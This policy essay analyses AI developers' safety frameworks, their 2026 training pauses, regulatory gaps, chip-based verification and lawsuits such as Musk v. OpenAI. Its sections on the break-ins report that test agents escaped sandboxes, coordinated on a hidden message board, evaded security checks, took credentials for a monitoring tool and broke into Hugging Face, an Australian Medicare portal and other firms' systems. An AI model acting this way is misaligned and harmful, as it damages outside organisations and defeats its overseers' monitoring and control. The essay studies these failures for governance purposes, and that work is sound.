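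The company mainly argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. In this reference's formula, displacement would cancel the benefit of the pause.

Anthropic learned of the trouble with the biology tests later, and a sensible commitment has to allow for new information. The argument about rivals is closer to time inconsistency, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. By its own account, it recognised then that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them, but it misjudged the politics.

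Anthropic changed the promise before it fell due, writing in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen. Changing a promise early and openly is more honest than breaking it when it falls due, but the public loses the protection either way. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic board member welcomed the end of "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want to be untied.

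*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, recounts that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitment is worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic also promised to maintain or improve the safeguards it introduced in 2025 and to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the board, must both approve.

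Anthropic has met at least one of its new voluntary goals early. It aimed to build, by January 2027, an automated system that matched all its bug bounty participants combined at finding holes in its biological and chemical weapons filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026. The work is useful, but the company chose the goal and judged the result itself, and missing the deadline would not have delayed any model.

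Anthropic has also kept changing the policy, publishing versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 within about three months of version 3.0. Its board must approve changes and consult the trust about them, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

### When a rival goes first

Other developers have also made their commitments depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser. Under it, the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend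 on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

Meta's definition of its thresholds has a similar effect. They depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, in a passage that METR quotes. Once a rival has released an equally capable model, Meta's own is no longer unique, so it could fall below the threshold without Meta having to announce an exception. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make biological weapons instead uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. A rival's release doesn't change either threshold, although under the OpenAI clause it can still change which safeguards are required.

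The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attempts to get help with a weapon and a rival's stopped only 30% (both figures are invented), attackers would mostly go to the rival, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards would prevent few attacks and annoy many legitimate users. But if OpenAI cut its own figure to 40%, it would still be more protective than the rival, and attackers could turn to OpenAI if the rival later fixed its model or a government shut the rival down. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might rule out such a cut, but OpenAI would judge whether it did. If every developer had such a clause, all their safeguards would gradually fall toward those of the least careful developer.

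The argument also applies only to harms that an attacker could cause with another developer's model, so it doesn't cover a developer losing control of its own model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a less protected model elsewhere would not have reduced the damage.

### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down more than once in 2026, although the evidence above might have suggested that developers would press on whatever happened.

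OpenAI first paused work after the Hugging Face attack. The company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and resumed them case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced a further pause on work with the forthcoming model Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run did not restart until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

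OpenAI's written commitment, the Preparedness Framework, covered part of this. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until about 1 September, but it acted in early August because it could not rule this out, before the requirement strictly applied. It cited no clause that required the two-week pause, and wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the extra monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

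OpenAI paused a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. It stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, so the pause exposed weaknesses that OpenAI could then repair.

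OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

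OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved a release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI cited Astra as an example of the models it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It did not say whether its Safety Advisory Group or its foundation's safety committee was involved in the decision.

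Anthropic's first slowdown of the year also came in the summer. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyberattack skills and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

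On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model's initial training. This delay was different because no particular incident prompted it. The company also moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and Anthropic was willing to hold this one back.

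| Decision | What came before it | How long it lasted | Who decided | Did a written commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI, which named no person or committee | Partly: safeguards during development became compulsory once Astra counted as Critical |
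| OpenAI's September pause | A research model's escape onto the internet | 11 days | OpenAI, which named no person or committee | OpenAI cited none |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | From September to at least 18 November | OpenAI, possibly with review by its safety bodies | Its framework bars release until OpenAI finds the severe risks sufficiently reduced |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Break-ins during its own tests | Several weeks | Anthropic | Nothing in version 3.0 of its policy did |
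| Anthropic's training delay | No particular incident | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic, whose chief executive announced it | Only if Anthropic judged that it had a significant lead |

### Why outsiders could not have predicted them

The published frameworks were a poor guide to what developers would do. In February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and nine months later it delayed a training run. OpenAI stopped training twice without citing a rule that required it to. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra matches a written commitment most closely, but even then OpenAI decided what counted as a sufficient reduction in risk.

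Incidents would have been a better guide to when developers paused. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed an escape, and Anthropic's summer pause came soon after it disclosed the break-ins. This fits the earlier inequality, under which a developer facing no fine pauses only if continuing would cost it more than pausing. To use invented figures, continuing after a widely reported attack might cost a developer $4bn in lost trust, while a two-week pause might cost $0.5bn, so it would pause. If making the model safe took six months and rivals used the time to catch up, pausing might cost $10bn, and the developer would continue.

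The training pauses of 2026 were short, so they are weak evidence about that harder case. The closest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned release that OpenAI held back for at least seven weeks. But OpenAI could still sell the original Astra, which must have made waiting easier. Developers who become cautious only after an incident will also act too late if the first incident is the catastrophe.

Investors may be more patient than critics of the industry assume. Anthropic's shares jumped on news of its November delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. That counts a little against the view of Rosenbacke and colleagues that investors betting on speed will not let companies slow down. But it is only one market reaction, and shareholders may have expected the six-week delay to cost very little.

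News reports differed on what Anthropic had stopped. The Associated Press described a delay to initial training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A rival deciding whether to slow down in response would need to know which it was and would want a way to check. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. Both can be true, but a rival couldn't use either claim to predict what Anthropic will do next time.

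The known cases are also a biased sample, because a developer has good reason to announce a pause but may never mention a worrying result that it didn't pause for. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex became controversial only because an outside group compared the company's conduct with its framework. Nobody knows how many similar decisions went unnoticed, so counting pauses can't show how often developers stop when they see danger.

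There is also no comparison group of developers under binding outcome limits. Under the state laws, each company writes its own standard, and the European Commission gained its powers to restrict models only in August 2026. Wang and colleagues found little evidence on whether mandatory or voluntary rules work better. Legally bound developers might have stopped sooner or for longer in 2026, or they might have stopped less often if their lawyers had treated the legal minimum as enough. To find out, researchers would need a record of every alarming test result at bound and unbound developers, including results after which work continued. Each developer currently decides how much of that record to publish.

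## Whether limits reach the decisions and developers from which serious harm comes

Limits can reduce the risk only from decisions they apply to. Laws for frontier developers focus on public release, but in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers while the companies were training or testing models. These incidents are the best available evidence of how much of the risk such laws cover.

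### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July began during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. Without being told to, they escaped their sealed environment, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems over several days.

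A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the research model.

The trouble began in May and June, when agents found ways to reach the internet and message one another during training runs that allowed neither. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The agents then overloaded a shared internal service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI's security team repaired the faults it knew about and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the agents' message board.

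Most of the public evidence about those early weeks comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclose in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the reviewers had six days in total at OpenAI's offices.

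On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had set the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026), a story from the news agency EFE. When the agent could not get the figures, it entered non-public parts of the portal and wrote files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

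OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the access happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). This wording could refer to either stage, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the breaches happened during evaluation. Either way, the model was unreleased and lacked the safeguards that public models usually have.

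Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed the break-in. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September, about 12 weeks after the break-in. It did so by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the message until the next day.

Anthropic's incidents also arose in testing. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. The models were doing hacking exercises in an outside evaluator's test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. According to The Nightly's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during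 safety testing*, Claude treated everything it could reach as part of the exercise and got in by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords. In one case, an internal research model identified the systems as real and stopped.

None of these incidents came close to the 50 deaths or $1bn of damage that the state laws use to define a catastrophe. They show where control has failed so far, but most of the risk may lie elsewhere. For example, if someone made a biological weapon with help from a released model, the harm would follow from the decision to release it, which is the kind of decision existing laws cover best.

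### What the law required

Several decisions by the developers made the break-ins possible. OpenAI ran capable models with reduced safeguards and resumed its tests before anyone understood the warnings. Anthropic began its tests without making sure the environment was sealed. No AI law in force that summer clearly prohibited any of these decisions.

California's SB 53 covers internal use mainly by requiring documents. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. OpenAI could have reported in early July that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, and then lawfully resumed testing.

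The act could have forbidden that only if OpenAI's own framework also forbade it. The framework required models at the Critical level to have safeguards during development, and OpenAI did not place any model at that level until September.

Of the three sets of incidents, the Hugging Face attack is the most likely to count as a "critical safety incident" that California requires developers to report. It could fall under the category for models that deceive their developer, because the agents evaded the company's automated security checks. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI's test measured hacking. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, though it later called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. The Medicare agent and Anthropic's models harmed outsiders but,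 as far as anyone has reported, did not deceive their developers, so California probably didn't require reports of those break-ins.

The Next Web points out that the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, including the duty to report serious incidents, begin once a developer places a model on the market, so they may not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Act also expressly excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part in the attack, could have been covered if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe. If a developer finds a model too dangerous to sell and keeps it for research, the model can therefore stay outside the duties meant for the most dangerous models.

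Ordinary criminal law forbids breaking into computers wherever the model used came from, but it usually requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-ins. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not directly answer when journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but the only police explanation it reports is that nobody had formally reported a crime, which doesn't settle whether the agent broke the law. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

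| Incident | Where it arose | Did an AI law forbid the decision? | Did an AI law require a report? | What did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Testing, after warnings in training | Not unless OpenAI's own framework did | Probably, in California | EU duties, for the internal model |
| Medicare portal, June | Internal training or testing | Not unless OpenAI's own framework did | Probably not | EU duties, for an unreleased model |
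| Anthropic's four break-ins | Testing | Not unless Anthropic's own framework did | Probably not | EU duties, for any model not on the market |

### What a stricter rule might have prevented

Whether another rule would have stopped the break-ins in the summer of 2026 is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's own estimates are encouraging. At the time, the company used software to monitor models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in the tests behind the attack. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

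Both figures come from OpenAI and from a test it already understood. It had used hindsight to improve the monitors for its investigation, so they might do less well against an unfamiliar attack. An alert also achieves little if staff respond as they did on 27 June.

A rule that required OpenAI to stop whenever an agent reached the internet without permission might have done more. It would have required a stop in late May, about three weeks before the Medicare break-in and six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Engineers saw the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until July. Under the rule, seeing the traffic would have been enough to require a stop. The rule might still have failed to stop the Medicare agent if it halted only the affected training runs. For Anthropic, a rule requiring someone to confirm that the environment was sealed before each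 hacking test would probably have been enough.

The proposed SAFE AI Act would require developers to test every model before internal use. That requirement alone wouldn't have prevented either developer's break-ins, which happened during the kind of tests that safety rules require. More testing could lead to more such incidents unless the law also covers how developers contain tests.

Australia plans to regulate this stage directly. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six duties that the government announced in November, including security controls throughout development, independent evaluation and rapid notice of significant incidents. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. Such an offence would apply whether or not anyone intended the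 break-in, and could cover a model that was never for sale. But the government had published no bill when it announced the plan, and does not expect to legislate until early 2027.

Reporting rules are likely to come sooner and meet less resistance. The Australian government has accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour within a set time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company was also preparing its own framework for disclosing misalignment during training and testing. Prompt reports would let victims repair their systems, but the kind Australia is considering could not have prevented the Medicare break-in, because OpenAI discovered it almost two months later.

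### What a limit on training would need

To limit training, a regulator first has to know that a large run is coming. The EU's AI Act partly meets this need by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing power in advance, notice can arrive while the model is still in training, though the developer doesn't have to wait for permission.

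A threshold for total computation would not be enough, because reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour after most of its training is complete. OpenAI found that agents increasingly tried to probe its systems during one such run for a model behind the July attack. The training sometimes rewarded them for this, which may have taught them to do it again. Developers would therefore have to notify the regulator of large reinforcement learning runs even when the underlying model was already on its list.

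The limit also needs conditions for continuing, and OpenAI's own practice offers a start. For its most severe alerts, the company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A law could make this practice binding by sending the same alerts to an outside evaluator and forbidding a restart without the evaluator's consent. Such a rule would have covered the decision in July to resume testing after the outage, and the evaluator could have asked why the service had failed.

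After the attack, two members of Congress proposed a weaker measure, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*, it would require companies to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models. Developers need that ability, but OpenAI could have stopped its evaluation on 27 June and its staff thought there was no need.

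Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee suggested a different condition. Companies could train models in Australia only if they gave the country's security agencies early access to them. This would give officials more information, but a developer that disliked the condition could train elsewhere.

Finally, someone has to verify that the developer is complying. An evaluator inside the company can inspect its logs and talk to staff, but a capable model may interfere with the evidence. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. The evaluator needs records that neither the model nor the developer can alter, and a way to find runs the developer never declared.

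### Commitments built into chips

Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to let foreign evaluators work inside their leading AI companies. Hardware-enabled commitments are meant to solve that problem by using features of AI chips to prove or enforce a promise about training. The researcher Yonadav Shavit set out one design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an earlier language model. It would work roughly as follows:

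1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps records of the whole run, such as its data and training settings.
3. Inspectors check that the recorded run really would have produced the snapshots, for instance by repeating short stretches of the training.
4. Authorities track who owns advanced chips, so that nobody can build up a large secret supply.

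Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a developer secretly used 2% of its chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors checked 150 chips at random (the figures are invented). They would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip involved (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). But they couldn't sample chips in a data centre they didn't know existed.

A stricter design would enforce the promise directly. Chips could be designed not to run in large groups without a digital licence that an outside body renewed every few weeks. If a developer failed to meet a condition, its licence would lapse and the run would stop. This limit would be fully binding, because the developer could not lift it alone unless it could tamper with the chips. The licensing body would also have enormous power, and could stop harmless work by mistake or for political reasons.

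Recent Nvidia data-centre chips can already produce signed evidence that they are genuine and running approved firmware, but this falls far short of proving what tens of thousands of linked chips are training without exposing the developer's secrets. The security features would also have to withstand an owner, possibly a government, who has the chips and years to attack them. Chips already in service would need at least new firmware, and those that could not be secured that way would keep working outside the verification system until their owners retired them. No frontier developer is known to have had a complete training run verified by these methods, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely on human inspectors and simpler evidence, such as chip sales and electricity use.

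Rosenbacke and colleagues note that American and Soviet inspectors gained access to each other's missile sites in 1987. This shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks, but training runs are much harder to count than missiles because, from outside, they look like any other heavy use of a data centre.

### Developers outside the limit

Even a limit that covers every stage of development can fail if the risk shifts to developers it doesn't bind. Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." How much risk shifts depends on who the unbound developers are and what the limit forbids.

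Domestic rivals are the easiest to deal with, since a general law can cover them all. The law still needs a threshold, and a developer below it may attract customers and staff from those above it. Regulators can lower the threshold as more companies become capable of building dangerous models, but they would then have to supervise a larger number of harmless companies.

National law constrains foreign developers much less than domestic ones. A government can stop a foreign company from selling a model in its territory, but an attacker abroad can still use the model against people there. The government can also restrict chip exports, which slows foreign training but doesn't make it safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei sees a perceived need to stay ahead of China as a constraint on how far democracies can slow down, so fear of displacement can weaken a limit before anyone has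 measured how much displacement occurs.

Openly released models are harder still to control, because nobody can recall the published weights and users can remove many of the safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the leading closed ones by about four months. In its account of the July attack, OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

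If that lag holds for dangerous abilities, a limit that keeps a closed model off the market for a year prevents misuse for about four months. For the other eight months, an attacker could use an open model instead. The limit might make matters slightly worse during that time, because the closed model would have had filters and its developer could have cut off an abuser's account.

However, the average lag of four months is only a rough guide to when open models will gain any particular dangerous ability. An open model that matches a closed one on general tests may be better or worse at designing a pathogen. Epoch also measured the gap while the leading developers were working at full speed. If open developers make progress partly by copying published methods or training on the leaders' outputs, a limit that slowed the leaders would also slow open developers, and the dangerous ability would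 arrive later than the four-month figure suggests. If open developers rely mainly on their own research, they would continue at the same pace and could overtake a leader that paused for more than four months.

Displacement matters much less for limits on how developers contain their tests. If OpenAI seals its test environments properly, no rival has a reason to seal its own less carefully, and Hugging Face is safer from OpenAI's agents whatever other companies do. Containment can be expensive, as the extra monitoring OpenAI adopted in August was. But a developer that must monitor its tests can keep developing its models, so it loses far less of its lead than one that must stop training. The incidents of 2026 therefore make a stronger case for containment rules than for a long halt to training by one country alone.

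### What a few months are worth

Advocates of limits can reply that four months is still useful, because defenders can prepare before attackers get the same tools. In October 2026, for instance, Australia took several government websites offline and urgently patched them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. If attackers had found the flaws first, the government might have learned of them from a break-in.

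Suppose defenders need R months to protect themselves against a new ability, and a limit gives them L months before attackers obtain it. If defenders start at once, people are exposed for R − L months instead of R, or not at all if L is larger than R. The table uses invented preparation times to show how much a four-month delay would shorten the exposure.

| Time defenders need | Exposure without a delay | Exposure after a four-month delay | Reduction |
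|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | None | 100% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 months | 67% |
| 24 months | 24 months | 20 months | 17% |
| No defence is possible | Permanent | Permanent, starting four months later | None |

The four-month delay helps most when a defence can be put in place quickly, as with many software flaws. Vaccines and protective equipment against an engineered disease may take years to develop and distribute, so the delay would remove only a small part of the exposure. If no defence exists, the delay only postpones the danger, but it still spares people four months of it, and someone might find a defence in that time.

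Defenders also have to use the delay to prepare. They can't test their systems against a model they can't access, so a limit that kept a dangerous model from everyone would lose much of its benefit. A better limit would stop general release but let security teams and vaccine researchers use the model under supervision. This requires the developer to keep the model secure, because a thief who copied the weights could end the delay on the first day.

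The reply is weakest when the danger comes from losing control of a model during development. A developer gains little from a four-month pause if it just waits and then runs the same test in the same environment. The pause would help if the developer used it to repair the environment, as OpenAI did during its summer pause, or to find out why its agents had misbehaved. But it would not protect anyone from a rival not bound by the limits that meanwhile trained an equally capable model with worse containment, and it might let that rival take the lead.

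## Whether private lawsuits can enforce limits

A rule about sealed test environments or delayed releases protects people only if someone acts when a developer breaks it. Private enforcement lets donors, shareholders, employees and victims sue without waiting for an official to act. But a court will hear them only if the law gives them a right to sue, and most such rights protect the plaintiff's own money or safety rather than the public's.

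| Basis of the suit | Who may sue | For what | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable promise | The state attorney general, trustees and some donors | Using a charity's assets for another purpose | Return of assets, or changes to the organisation |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Failing to balance profit against the public benefit | Mostly orders to the directors |
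| Contract | The parties, and outsiders they meant to benefit | Breaking the promise | Damages, or sometimes performance |
| California's SB 53 | The Attorney General, and employees who suffer retaliation | Breaking the act | Penalties, or protection for the employee |
| Accident | People whom a model has harmed | Their losses | Damages, usually after the harm |

### A donor's lawsuit: Musk v. OpenAI

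A charity must use its assets for its charitable purposes. Until 1964, only the Attorney General could enforce that duty in California. The state's Supreme Court then allowed people with a "special interest" in a charity to enforce it too, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. Elon Musk relied on this rule when he sued OpenAI in August 2024, a year after founding a rival company, xAI.

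Musk had given OpenAI about $38m between 2016 and 2020. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, recounts what its founders told him. In 2017 they were discussing a for-profit arm, and Musk said he would stop paying unless they committed to remaining a nonprofit. Sam Altman, now the chief executive, replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Greg Brockman, another founder, gave similar assurances but wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.)

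Musk left the board in February 2018. The following year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns for investors, and moved its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1bn in 2019 and agreed to invest another $10bn in January 2023.

By the time of the trial, Musk had two claims against OpenAI. The first was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given OpenAI money on condition that it stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. The second was unjust enrichment. He said OpenAI and its leaders had unfairly profited from his gifts. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach of trust.

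Elon Musk asked for remedies that would have transformed OpenAI. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted $150bn paid into a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts the sum at up to $134bn and adds that he wanted Altman removed. The judge took the possibility of such orders seriously. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring immediately, but Fortune (2025) reported that she thought the whole case would depend on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust.

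On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not reach the merits of his case. To be in time, each claim had to rest on harm that he discovered, or should have discovered, after a cut-off date. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he didn't learn the full extent until Microsoft's largest investment. OpenAI replied that it had announced the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and that Altman had sent Musk a draft of its terms even earlier.

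The verdict was only advisory, so the judge had the final decision. She accepted the verdict the same day, saying that substantial evidence supported it and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot". She adopted it in a written order two days later.

So nobody decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether anyone had profited unjustly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also didn't reach the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, as saying the decision was "a substantive one" because Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Savitt may be right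 about Musk's motives, but that doesn't settle what OpenAI owed the public.

Musk said he would appeal, but other claims in the case are still open, so he first needs either the end of the whole case or a separate final judgment on the part he lost. He asked for a separate judgment on 19 May. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reported months later that the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that he had said he would appeal. The rest of the California case is mainly about competition between AI companies, and a mediator is trying to settle it.

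Donors did gain a favorable ruling in January, when Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor can enforce the terms of a gift, even one that reached the charity through an intermediary. An appeals court could disagree, and other judges don't have to follow her, but the ruling makes similar suits easier to start. The trial also forced the disclosure of private notes and testimony that no safety statute would have made OpenAI publish.

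A donor's lawsuit can enforce safety limits only against a developer that took charitable money, and it enforces the donor's wishes, which may conflict with safety. Musk alleged that his donations to OpenAI came with two conditions, one of which was that it make its technology open source. If a court had applied that condition to the weights of a dangerous model, OpenAI would have had to publish them and would have lost the ability to switch the model off.

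Time limits on filing suit also make it hard to enforce promises that are broken gradually. A donor who sues after the first small change may have too little evidence of a breach, and one who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline. Courts are slow compared with AI development. Twenty-one months passed between Musk's complaint and the verdict, and OpenAI completed its restructuring in the meantime.

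The California Attorney General, who has the clearest right to enforce charitable promises, declined to join Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, so the case depended on a rich competitor with a grievance. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) conclude that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

### Shareholders with a mission to enforce

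OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter.

Only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation over how they balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, at least the lesser of 2% or $2m worth. Under the statute, directors owe the public no duty based on its interest in the company's mission.

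A stock market listing would greatly reduce the stake that OpenAI's shareholders need to sue. At the company's valuation of $852bn in the spring of 2026, the required 2% was worth about $17bn, which few investors other than Microsoft and OpenAI's own foundation could match. If the company were listed at the same valuation, $2m of shares, or roughly 0.0002% of the total, would be enough. A small pension fund or a few hundred concerned individuals could then bring a case.

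A lawsuit against the directors would still probably fail. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If half of a developer's safety staff want to delay a model and half want to release it, a board that hears both sides and chooses release has easily met that test. A court might intervene if the directors had refused to read the test results, or if one of them stood to gain from a side deal. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest, although a director with valuable shares has an obvious reason to prefer release.

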